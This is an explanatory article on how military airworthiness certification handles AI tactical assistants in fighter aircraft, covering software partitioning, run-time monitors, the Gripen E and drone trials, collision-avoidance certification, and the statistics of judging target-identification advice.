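# Who Checks an AI's Tactical Advice to Fighter Pilots? Airworthiness Certification and What It Leaves Out

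## What does an airworthiness approval cover?

Airworthiness certification is how a state decides whether a military aircraft is safe to fly. Engineers compare the design with published criteria, a named official accepts any remaining risk, and an airworthiness authority issues an approval. The process developed around wings, engines and flight controls. Developers are now adding tactical assistants to fighters. These AI programs advise the pilot on threats, targets and manoeuvres but do not fire weapons themselves. Their advice can be badly wrong even when the rest of the aircraft works as designed, so it matters who, if anyone, has to check the advice before a pilot relies on it.

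Suppose a fighter on patrol detects an aircraft far beyond visual range. The tactical assistant labels the contact hostile and recommends a long-range missile shot. The fighter is flying perfectly, but the contact is a friendly aircraft whose identification transponder, the radio that answers coded challenges from its own side, has failed. If the pilot takes the advice, the missile will probably work as designed and may kill a friendly crew.

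### From radar echo to advice

A tactical assistant starts with sensor data. The fighter's radar measures the range, bearing and speed of whatever reflects its pulses. An infrared sensor may pick up heat from the same object, a warning receiver detects other aircraft's radar signals, and a datalink brings in detections from elsewhere. Software matches detections that come from the same object and combines them into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading.

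The next step, identifying the contact, is the hard part. The fighter transmits a coded challenge, and a friendly transponder sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the contact is a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a neutral aircraft without the military codes or a friend with a broken transponder would also stay silent. So the software also has to weigh the kind of radar the contact is using, the pattern of its echo, where it came from and whether it is keeping to an agreed corridor.

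Once a contact has a label, the assistant ranks its danger by how soon it could shoot and at whom. The label and the ranking together make up the threat assessment. The assistant then produces an engagement recommendation, which covers whether to attack the contact, when, and with which missile. It may instead advise turning away.

In the example, the only error is in the identity step. The track is accurate, and the ranking and the shot are both sensible for a hostile aircraft at that range and closing speed. An engineer who tested every other stage would find no faults.

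### Who signs, and for what

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (Instruction 5030.61), in force since 3 December 2024, governs airworthiness for US military air systems. It defines airworthiness as the ability of an air system configuration to "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved usage limits. An approval therefore applies only to a particular build of hardware and software, used within those limits.

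Each military department has an airworthiness authority, a general, admiral or civilian equivalent with a legal mandate to develop and enforce the rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), the policy directive that implements the instruction, assigns this role to the commander of Air Force Materiel Command. That commander appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority, who leads the engineers doing the assessments.

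The Department of Defense also requires the office that runs the process to be "sufficiently independent of any acquisition program and operational influence" to assess aircraft objectively. A programme manager answers for cost and schedule, and discovering a wing spar problem late is bad for both. An operational commander wants aircraft available. Even an honest manager or commander might therefore be the wrong person to judge the evidence.

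The engineers' work is mostly careful record-keeping. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a separate procedural instruction, set out the steps. The Air Force reissued it on 30 June 2025, according to the Air Force Test Center. Under the 2024 text, the programme's chief engineer first wrote a certification basis, which described the aircraft and its intended usage and listed the criteria it had to meet, with the method of showing compliance with each. The Technical Airworthiness Authority had to approve that document. The chief engineer then gathered test and analysis data and matched them to each criterion in a compliance report. The authority's own experts reviewed the report and recorded where the design did and did not comply.

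The Air Force treated each failed criterion as a sign of a potential safety-of-flight hazard. The programme manager had to remove the hazard or find an official entitled to accept the risk. Engineers rated the risk for severity and likelihood under the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The technical authority had to coordinate on serious and high risks, and the airworthiness authority on high ones, before anyone asked the responsible official to accept them. With the acceptance on file, the technical authority could approve the design by issuing either a Military Type Certificate, for a design in substantial compliance, or a Military Flight Release, for a riskier design flying for a limited time, typically in flight test.

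The airworthiness authority can refuse approval, but its power isn't absolute, even on airworthiness. Where a timely assessment or approval is not feasible, the Department of the Air Force lets military commanders choose to fly the mission anyway, with prudent measures to reduce the risk.

### The criteria handbook

The criteria come from a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. GlobalSpec's commercial standards catalogue reproduces the scope statement in its entry for *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). The handbook runs to 527 pages and applies to every kind of military air system, crewed or uncrewed, fixed-wing or rotary. It is guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement. A programme and its airworthiness authority select criteria from it to draw up the certification basis for a particular aircraft. The Air Force still maintains the handbook. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF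 Airworthiness Certification Library* lists a ninth change notice, from November 2024.

The body of the handbook has seventeen technical chapters, according to Standards.ie's listing of the same 2014 edition. Their subjects include systems engineering, structures, propulsion, crew systems, avionics, electrical power, maintenance, materials and cargo. No chapter title mentions target identification or tactics. Judging by their titles, though, chapter 15 (computer systems and software) and chapter 17 (armaments and stores integration) might cover a tactical assistant.

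Chapter 15 matters most for software on which safe flight depends. In *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), the US Air Force's airworthiness engineers discussed AI under this chapter. They noted that developers were exploring learned software for both "mission critical" and safety-critical applications, but their advice dealt with the safety-critical ones. They warned that such software can be non-deterministic and that ordinary testing may not verify it well enough, and they asked programmes to consult them early. A tactical assistant may have the same weaknesses, but the advice doesn't cover it unless it supports a safety-critical function.

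In chapter 17, a "store" is anything the aircraft carries on a rack or pylon, such as a missile. Engineers check whether the aircraft can carry and release the store safely, including whether a missile could strike the tail as it leaves or a stray signal could release it. Where the missile goes afterwards and why the pilot chose that target are separate matters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, makes much the same distinction when it approves military equipment on aircraft it certifies. Its *Order 8110.101A* provides for several levels of approval. The fullest covers the equipment, its installation and its operation, while a lower level is called "safe carriage".

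### British and European definitions

The US definition of airworthiness focuses on the flight, while European definitions focus on the people who could be hurt. The European Defence Agency's *Acronyms and Definitions Document* (2025) defines airworthiness as the ability of an aircraft, or other airborne equipment, to operate without significant hazard to aircrew, ground crew, passengers or other third parties. Britain long used almost the same words, which are quoted in *Airworthiness*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The *MAA Master Glossary* (2026), a consultation draft from the British regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, replaces the list of people with "First Parties, Second Parties" and third parties, but still describes airworthiness as "a technical attribute of materiel".

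The two traditions differ less in practice than on paper. *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, an Air Force briefing, states that before an approval an official must accept the residual risk to aircrew, ground crew, passengers and other third parties. The European list covers the same groups.

However, the phrase "third parties" in the European definition, taken alone, could include the friendly crew in the example, who are in danger and not aboard the fighter. Does the definition therefore make the tactical assistant's mistake an airworthiness matter?

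An airworthiness approval probably does not cover advice about whom to attack, though the texts don't clearly rule it out. The British phrase about materiel suggests that airworthiness concerns hazards in the machine rather than choices of target. The Military Aviation Authority also has a broader term, Air Safety, which includes airworthiness, and it states that Air Safety "does not address survivability in a hostile environment". This exclusion covers the danger an enemy poses to a British aircraft, so it would apply to a tactical assistant that overlooked a real threat. The definitions do not mention the danger a British aircraft poses to friendly forces, so the criteria that engineers apply are a better guide to that case. These closely follow the American ones. According to the change record in the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018),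 the agency revised all its criteria that year to align them with MIL-HDBK-516C.

Airworthiness regulations include some equipment that only gives advice, so the tactical assistant's advisory role does not by itself explain why regulators leave it alone. The British draft has a new entry for the airborne collision avoidance system, which uses other aircraft's transponder signals to advise the pilot about possible conflicts, where the danger is a collision. Because the authority includes only terms that its regulations use, the entry shows that those regulations refer to the system.

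### Does airworthiness ignore the mission?

US military airworthiness rules take the mission into account. The Department of Defense defines an airworthiness assessment as an independent technical evaluation of an air system "for its intended mission", and it counts any weapons the aircraft will employ as part of that system. The Department of the Air Force went further in its 2024 procedure. Where a military aircraft builds on a civil approval, the chief engineer had to make sure that the Air Force evaluated the "installation, compatibility, and operation" of military mission equipment as part of its own approval.

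One could make a decent argument from this that the airworthiness authority should examine tactical advice. The assistant exists for the mission, the missile is part of the air system, and this piece of mission equipment operates by giving advice. One could also cite the Department's definition of a critical safety item, which includes equipment whose failure or malfunction could cause "an unacceptable risk of personal injury or loss of life".

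The problem with the argument is that "mission" in these documents means how people will use the aircraft. Air Force commands had to define the intended operating environment and mission usage for each aircraft type, and the certification basis began from that description. An aircraft that will carry heavy bombs through rough air at low level puts different loads on its wings from one that cruises high with two light missiles, so it needs different structural evidence. Once the mission has determined the loads, speeds and stores, engineers at this stage assess whether the aircraft can fly that way safely, not whether it will win.

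The Department's wording supports this. An airworthiness approval affirms an appropriate level of "safety of flight". When a US authority relies on a foreign approval, it must address any difference in mission "in terms of the appropriate level of safety". The definition of "operating environment" lists temperatures, loads, moisture, radiation, the electromagnetic spectrum, maintenance and ground handling. The list is open-ended, but everything on it can wear out or disrupt a machine, and it does not mention enemy forces or friendly aircraft with failed transponders.

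An aircraft can be safe to fly without being able to succeed in its mission, and vice versa. A fighter with a dead radar may be safe to fly but useless in combat. One with a cracked wing might complete its mission and break up on a later flight. The services have operational testers judge mission success by trying systems with real users in realistic conditions.

The airworthiness authority can still check some aspects of the tactical assistant, such as whether its computer overheats or interferes with navigation, and whether its display covers up a low-altitude warning. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI in safety-related systems and in digital architectures that influence an air system's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A recommended turn arguably influences the flight path through the pilot,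 and a turn that overstresses the wing or ends in a hillside is clearly a flight safety problem. Labelling another aircraft hostile, however, changes only what the pilot believes about that aircraft.

The fighter in the example passes all the certifying engineer's checks. It took off safely, is flying within its limits and can land. The missile will leave the rail cleanly. The assistant's computer is running cool, and its display hides nothing the pilot needs in order to fly. All of this would be equally true if the contact were an enemy. The safety-of-flight evidence would also be the same for a version of the assistant that called half of all friendly aircraft hostile, as long as it had the same computer, wiring, display and manoeuvre limits.

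## How is tactical software kept out of the airworthiness case?

A certifying engineer can ignore a change in the tactical assistant's advice only if the change cannot disturb the software that keeps the aircraft flying. In many aircraft, tactical and flight software share computers and data, so even a minor new function might influence a safety-critical one, which often forces a recertification, according to Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen*. Newer designs avoid this by separating the tactical software from the flight software.

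### Partitions in time and memory

Avionics developers grade software by what its failure would do to the aircraft. DO-178B, a civil standard that the Swedish manufacturer Saab applies to its Gripen E fighter, sets 66 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 for Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects. It sets none for Level E software, which has no effect on safety. If programs of different levels share a computer without being isolated from each other, all of them must meet the highest level among them, because a bug in the least important one could make the others fail.

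A partition is a protected share of the computer. Each program gets its own area of memory, and the processor stops it from writing anywhere else. A bug in the tactical assistant may corrupt the assistant's own list of tracks, but it can't overwrite the numbers that set the angle of the tail.

The operating system also divides processor time into fixed slots. Suppose the computer repeats a cycle every 20 milliseconds, with 8 milliseconds reserved for flight control and 6 for the assistant. If the assistant hangs, the operating system cuts it off when its 6 milliseconds end, and flight control starts on schedule. Without fixed slots, a surge in radar contacts could keep the processor busy while an unstable aircraft waited for its next steering correction.

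Engineers have to verify the partitioning to the highest level, including anything the programs still share, such as data buses. But once they have shown that no program in the tactical partition, even a badly broken one, can interfere with programs outside it, they have no airworthiness reason to study the particular program running there.

### What may pass into flight control

The assistant needs flight data because it can't recommend a shot without the fighter's own speed and height. Designers can give it this data without letting it change anything. Acquisition Talk, in *How the Saab Gripen fighter can rapidly develop and deploy software* (2022), described this as "read" access without "write" privileges.

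Software that only advises can be kept almost entirely separate from flight control, because its output goes to a display and the pilot moves the stick. Software that steers the aircraft needs some channel into flight control, but designers can keep it narrow. The tactical program may request a heading, height or speed, much as an autopilot would. The certified flight control software then calculates how to move the control surfaces and rejects any request outside its limits.

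### A simple monitor over a complex program

Range checks can miss a series of requests that are each reasonable but together fly the aircraft into a hill. Run-time assurance is meant to catch these. A small, thoroughly checked monitor watches the aircraft's state while a complex program flies it. If the aircraft is about to leave the safe region, the monitor disconnects the complex program and starts a simple recovery manoeuvre.

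The hard part is to intervene late enough not to be a nuisance and early enough to work. Take an aircraft descending at *v* metres per second. If recovery starts after a delay of *t* seconds and then gives a steady upward acceleration *a*, the aircraft loses

*h* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

metres before it levels out. At 100 metres per second, with a one-second delay and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared (about four times gravity), it loses 100 metres during the delay and another 125 in the pull-up. The monitor therefore has to act at least 225 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the height measurement and the terrain map. F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. It compares the predicted flight path with stored terrain and, if the pilot doesn't react in time, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

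Engineers certify the monitor, the switch and the recovery. The monitored program can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument doesn't depend on the program being right.

This works because a simple program can measure height, speed and terrain. A monitor for hostile labels would be much harder to build, since it would need a reliable way to identify the contact, and the assistant could use that too. A monitor could enforce a few crude rules, such as blocking a shot at anything that returns a valid friendly reply, but that rule would not protect the friendly aircraft with the failed transponder.

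### The Gripen E and Centaur

Saab built the Gripen E around this kind of separation. In *Split Avionics Works*, Saab says that 10% of the code is flight-critical and 90% is tactical, and promises that new tactical features won't require recertifying the flight-critical part. Saab's Johan Segertoft told FlightGlobal that it took seven years to work out how best to divide the software.

This separation makes testing faster. Valpolini reported in *Flexibility* that Saab can fly prototype software alongside the flight-critical code. On the older Gripen C/D, testing a new idea in a real setting took around 12 months. Saab says it now takes four weeks, though it also credits a faster flight-test process.

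In 2025 Saab put a much more ambitious program into the tactical part: Centaur, an AI agent for air combat that the German company Helsing trained by having it fight itself in simulation. Its inputs include sensor data, the mission plan and the rules of engagement, and its outputs include manoeuvres and target engagement (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*). According to Helsing (2025), in tests over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, the Gripen's pilot gave Centaur control of the aircraft and could take it back at any time. Centaur went beyond a tactical assistant by flying the manoeuvres itself, but its cues to the pilot to fire were engagement recommendations.

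The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of the engagements, and sometimes cut off data from the supporting command aircraft to see whether Centaur could work without it. The weapons were simulated, as TWZ reported in *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Saab test pilot Marcus Wandt, who flew one of the sorties, said the agent used the full flight envelope without exceeding operational limits, according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*. This is good evidence that the separation worked. Saab was also able to fly these tests in civil airspace, on a production-standard jet.

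The tests offer much less evidence about the advice. Helsing's announcement gives no score, count of good and bad firing cues, or error rate. Only the third test used a real opponent, a Gripen D with a human crew. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reported that the other two ran via a simulator, but the companies describe three flights. The Gripen D played the enemy. The published accounts mention no friendly or neutral contact that Centaur had to recognise and leave alone, so an agent that treated every contact as hostile might have done just as well.

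Separated software can still communicate with the rest of the aircraft. According to Felstead, Segertoft stressed that Centaur ran in the heart of the avionics and communicated with the flight controls, the sensors and "everything". The airworthiness case therefore depends on how well Saab controls those connections.

Saab had been flying its own AI agents on the Gripen E for around two years by the autumn of 2026, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Their tasks have included area denial and battle damage assessment. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment, and that the only hold-up was how quickly Sweden's procurement agency and air force could absorb them. He suggested that this might take "months, or single digits of years". Saab also continues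 to develop Centaur with Helsing.

### Flight and mission autonomy in US drones

The US Air Force makes a similar split in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Flight autonomy software handles basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy software determines how to carry out a distant pilot's orders. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat" (*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

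The article describes a test in which one of these jets, the YFQ-44A, changed its mission software in the air. It flew a set of test points under a program from the company Shield AI, then repeated them under one from Anduril, the jet's manufacturer. This showed that either program could command the aircraft through the same interface. Anduril's account doesn't indicate which program made better tactical decisions.

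A common interface mainly helps the Air Force buy software from competing suppliers, but it also reduces certification work. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), an Air Force briefing, lists the benefits of two government designs. The design for mission systems, such as sensors and their processing, offers "no airworthiness impacts for updates" because it isolates flight and safety functions, while the design for autonomy offers only "reduced airworthiness impacts". The difference is probably deliberate, since mission autonomy directs where the aircraft flies and sensor processing doesn't. A tactical assistant on a crewed fighter would fit better with the mission systems. If so, a new version that identified contacts differently could, by design, reach the fleet without any airworthiness review.

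The aircraft manufacturers are responsible for integrating the two kinds of software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Integration establishes that orders and data cross the interface correctly, but an order to attack the wrong aircraft can also cross it correctly.

The programme is moving quickly. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for both the aircraft and the mission autonomy software (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), although as of 28 September it had still not chosen between software suppliers (Shephard Media, *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*). In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight, and the YFQ-44A's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov, *F-22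 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*).

The YFQ-44A has also launched an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target, as Military Times reported in *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. These launches tested whether the aircraft, its links and its weapon work together. With a digital target, the testers decide what the contact is before the aircraft takes off.

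### The X-62A

In a close dogfight, tactics and flying are nearly the same thing, so an agent has to control the aircraft continuously and close to its limits, rather than just request a new heading occasionally. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this with real aircraft using the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16.

Engineers originally developed the jet to imitate other aircraft, so its computers already had to handle experimental control software that might misbehave. They use a form of run-time assurance, monitoring the aircraft while the experimental software flies it. If the aircraft exceeds a set limit, the computers disconnect the software and return control to the safety pilot, who acts as the recovery system.

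The team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023, an AI agent fought a crewed F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, and the agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow in practice combat.

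DARPA's tests measured whether a learned agent could fly aggressively near another aircraft without endangering either. DARPA did not publish who won. The agent didn't have to identify its opponent, since there was only one and everyone knew which aircraft it was. The number of software changes also shows that when the tactical program flies the aircraft directly, engineers can't update only the tactics and leave the flight-critical code alone.

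### Collision avoidance: advice that regulators do certify

Collision avoidance systems only give advice, yet civil regulators require evidence that the advice is good, because bad advice can cause a crash. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

TCAS uses transponder replies to estimate how long nearby aircraft will take to reach their closest point. It issues its instruction when about 15 to 35 seconds remain, depending on altitude. If both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

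To test the advice, engineers first define the failure. In their simulations, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They use recorded radar tracks to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, generate a very large number of encounters from it, and run each one with and without the system. The main result is the risk ratio:

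risk ratio = collision risk with the system ÷ collision risk without it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, limits this ratio for the system's logic under standard conditions. The limit is 0.18 if the other aircraft doesn't carry the system, 0.32 if it does but its crew doesn't respond, and 0.04 if its crew does respond. Out of 1,000 encounters that would otherwise end in collision, those limits allow 180, 320 and 40 collisions.

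The last figure is the worst because each unit's choice of direction assumes that the other crew will cooperate. That assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the crew of a cargo jet received one to descend. The Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and 71 people died in the collision. A later version of TCAS was better at reversing its advice when one aircraft doesn't comply. Engineers had found a weakness in the advice itself and put the correction into the certified standard.

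The simulations also include a standard pilot model, which assumes that the pilot responds to the first instruction after five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The ratios therefore measure the combined effect of the advice and a pilot who follows it promptly, and a slower pilot gets less protection.

The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, is closer to modern AI. Its designers didn't write all the rules by hand. They assigned a very high cost to a collision and smaller costs to alerts and reversals, and a computer worked out the cheapest advice in each situation:

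*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

*s* is the situation, including relative height, climb rates and the time left, and *a* is a possible piece of advice. *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the situation becomes *s*′ a moment later, and *J* is the lowest expected total cost from there on. The computer solves this in advance and stores the results in a table. The table does not change in flight, so testers can run millions of encounters with the same logic that aircraft will carry. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, published the standard for the main airliner version in 2018.

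Regulators have therefore certified advice even when a computer generated the logic and a human was in the loop. They had advantages that a tactical assistant's testers would lack, such as plentiful recordings of ordinary traffic and an agreed definition of failure. They also had a clear reason to do the work, because a wrong "descend" can destroy the aircraft they are certifying, whereas a wrong "hostile" destroys a different aircraft.

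### The case for separation, and where it leaks

The best argument for separation is that enemies can change their tactics and equipment faster than software can be certified. If an opponent's radar starts using a new signal, an assistant with last year's data may classify a dangerous fighter as harmless, and a pilot could die before an update is approved. In an article that Acquisition Talk quoted, Saab claimed that it could update the Gripen's AI decision support across an operator's whole fleet within hours. Separation also lets airworthiness engineers, who have no particular expertise in telling friends from enemies, spend their time on what they know well, the code that can crash the aircraft.

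The drawback is that the strictest reviewer in the system does not assess the tactical software. An update that takes hours to install may change thousands of possible recommendations, and proof that the partitions still hold does not show whether any of those recommendations are sound. Returning the software to airworthiness review would probably be a poor remedy, because the engineers would have no criteria for judging a hostile label and every update would slow down. A separate reviewer for the advice would make more sense, with comparable power to refuse it and tests quick enough to keep up with the updates.

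Separating tactical software from the flight controls doesn't fully protect flight safety, because the software's advice can still affect the controls through the pilot. Terrain is the easiest case to deal with. If the assistant recommends a hard descending turn to escape a missile, and the pilot follows it towards a ridge, a ground-collision monitor can still intervene, whatever the reason for the descent.

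Fuel is more difficult. Suppose a fighter has 2,400 kilograms left and needs 1,500 to get home. The assistant recommends a chase that burns 800 and adds 300 to the trip home. The fighter then has 1,600 kilograms and needs 1,800. A warning set at 1,000 kilograms has not sounded, and the aircraft has stayed within its limits for speed, height and load. A better monitor could calculate the fuel needed to get home, but that may depend on which airfields are open and whether a tanker is on its way. This is mission information, so the monitor would have to rely on some of the data that the designers had tried to keep out of the safety case.

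The failure to cover enemy missiles is an even bigger gap. Suppose the assistant advises the pilot to hold course for another 20 seconds to get a better shot. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the fighter ends up 12 kilometres closer to the enemy aircraft, which may put it within range of the enemy's missile. A flight safety monitor would detect only that the fighter was flying straight and level, within all its airworthiness limits.

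## How can tactical advice be judged right or wrong?

A reviewer with the power to reject a tactical assistant would need a standard for doing so. Collision avoidance has an agreed definition of failure, but tactical advice is harder to judge. "Correct" can mean that the assistant identified the contact correctly, stated the right degree of confidence, or recommended the best available action, and advice can be correct in any one of these senses but wrong in the other two.

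### Identity, confidence and choice

Correctness is easiest to define for identity labels. A label is right if it matches whether the contact was actually hostile. In the example of the friendly aircraft with the failed transponder, the label was wrong, however reasonable it looked at the time.

The assistant's confidence can be judged only over many contacts. If it reports an 80% chance that a contact is hostile and the contact proves friendly, that isn't necessarily a mistake, since the assistant allowed a 20% chance of it. But if it gives the same figure for 100 contacts, about 80 of them should prove hostile. Statisticians call an assistant well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right.

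Astronomers face a similar problem when software estimates the probability that a moving speck is a near-Earth object. One test in *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) adds up these probabilities to get an expected number of objects and compares it with the true count. For the 100 contacts above, the expected number is 80, and chance alone would typically shift the true count by √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A count of 75 would therefore be unremarkable, but 68 is three times the usual scatter below the prediction, so by the astronomers' rule the software would be systematically overconfident. They also check the predictions separately in probability bands 0.1 wide, so that overconfidence in one band can't cancel out underconfidence in another.

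Good calibration alone doesn't make an assistant's estimates useful. If 5% of all contacts are hostile, an assistant that gives every contact a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a pilot tell which ones are hostile. Estimates can also be right on average and wrong for a subgroup. Suppose the assistant rates 100 contacts as 90% likely to be hostile, and 90 of them are. If 90 of the contacts came from enemy territory and 88 of those were hostile, then only 2 of the other 10 were. The remaining 8 might be allies flying home with battle damage.

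An engagement recommendation is correct, in the sense that matters most to a commander, if no other action had a better expected result given the information available at the time. Such a recommendation can still end badly. Suppose the evidence made the contact with the failed transponder 97% likely to be hostile, and the commander allowed pilots to fire at 90% or above. The recommendation to shoot was then defensible, even though the shot killed a friendly crew, as about 3 in 100 such shots will.

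Bad decisions can also end well. If the assistant recommends a shot at a contact that is only 55% likely to be hostile, and the contact turns out to be an enemy bomber, a squadron that judges its software by results will wrongly trust the assistant more.

### What nobody learns afterwards

These tests need facts that are seldom available in combat. An aircraft hit at long range may fall into the sea or behind enemy lines, where nobody can inspect the wreck. If the pilot holds fire, the contact usually flies away and its identity stays unknown. Wrong shots are also easier to discover than missed enemies. An allied squadron may notice that an aircraft is missing, but an enemy that the assistant labelled harmless may never be identified unless it goes on to attack someone.

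Advice can lead to evidence that seems to support it. If the assistant calls a neutral fighter hostile, the pilot may turn towards it and lock on with radar. The neutral pilot may be alarmed and turn to face the threat, which makes the neutral fighter look more hostile than it did before the advice.

A reviewer judging the choice also has to know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the assistant advises the pilot to turn away, and the pilot gets home safely. The advice may have avoided an ambush. Or the other aircraft may have been short of fuel and about to leave, and the fighter gave up the airspace unnecessarily. Only the enemy pilot could know which was true, and even that pilot may not have decided what to do.

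Exercises solve part of the problem, because the organisers know who is who and can replay the engagement. But they don't show how the alternatives would have worked against a real opponent, because the "enemy" is a colleague following a script or a best guess about how that opponent would fight.

### Why so many "hostile" labels are wrong

Even where true identities are known, a high accuracy figure can mislead. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 unidentified contacts are hostile, and the assistant catches 95% of those and mislabels 2% of the rest.

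It will correctly label 47.5 contacts hostile, on average, and wrongly label 2% of 950, which is 19. That makes 66.5 "hostile" labels, of which 19, or about 29%, are wrong. The assistant's overall accuracy is nearly 98%, yet more than a quarter of the contacts it calls hostile are not. (An assistant that never called anything hostile would score 95%.)

The general formula is

share of "hostile" labels that are right = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

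where *b* is the share of contacts that are hostile, *s* is the share of hostile contacts that the assistant catches, and *f* is the share of other contacts that it mislabels. The assistant's designers control *s* and *f*. The war determines *b*, and it makes an enormous difference:

| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Correct "hostile" labels | Wrong "hostile" labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
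|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 81% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

The software is identical in all three rows. A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts is convenient for the testers, but it corresponds to the bottom row. A tense patrol near civil air routes, before any fighting has started, is closer to the top row. The share of wrong labels in a test report therefore means little unless the report also gives the mix of contacts.

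An assistant could allow for this by starting from a realistic estimate of how many contacts are hostile and adjusting it for each piece of evidence. But someone has to supply the estimate, and it may be out of date by the second day of a war.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether a 71% chance of a hostile contact justifies a shot depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed one. Shooting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it goes wrong only if the contact isn't hostile. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Shooting is the better choice when

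(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). The firing threshold is therefore

*p*\* = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a commander considers a wrong shot nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a wrong shot is 99 times as bad, it is 0.99.

The commander has to judge this ratio, because engineers can estimate *p* but can't measure how many escaped bombers are worth one allied crew. The ratio also depends on the situation. Failing to shoot at a hostile contact is far worse if it is heading for an aircraft carrier, and shooting at one that isn't hostile is far worse if the sky is full of airliners. "Not hostile" covers airliners, allies and empty drones, and a commander would want to weigh the harm of shooting at each separately. A developer who builds a fixed threshold into the assistant has made this judgement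 on the commander's behalf, perhaps without noticing. So has anyone who ranks assistants by plain accuracy, because counting all mistakes equally implies a threshold of 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.9, the "hostile" label in the worked example doesn't justify a shot by itself, because it is right only 71% of the time. For the label to be right 90% of the time, the assistant would have to mislabel only about 0.56% of harmless contacts as hostile, instead of 2%, while still catching 95% of the hostile ones.

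Poor calibration can shift the threshold for firing without anyone deciding to change it. If the assistant overstates the odds that a contact is hostile by a factor of two, a reported 90% means a true probability of about 82%. A pilot whose threshold is a reported 90% believes that shooting and holding fire carry equal expected harm at that point, when shooting actually carries twice as much.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the pilot can ask a command aircraft to check the contact, the check is always right, and the delay is a fifth as bad as a missed shot. If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed one, asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.98. Real checks are less reliable, and an approaching missile may leave no time for one. But an assistant that offers only "shoot" or "don't shoot" can give bad advice even when it picks the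 better of the two, because asking may be better than either.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose a commander wants an assistant that mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 non-hostile contacts. If 50 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, meeting that standard would cut the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong from 29% to about 2%.

To demonstrate such a rate, testers could show the assistant a long series of non-hostile contacts and hope for no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a clean run has to be so long that an assistant with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

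0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence. If each test flight met ten suitable contacts, 3,000 trials would take 300 flights, whereas the whole X-62A dogfighting campaign had 21. If the commander worries mainly about friendly aircraft with failed transponders, all 3,000 contacts must be such aircraft.

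Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the version tested. An update that takes hours to install can make the results of 3,000 trials obsolete, unless there is a good argument that it did not change the relevant behaviour.

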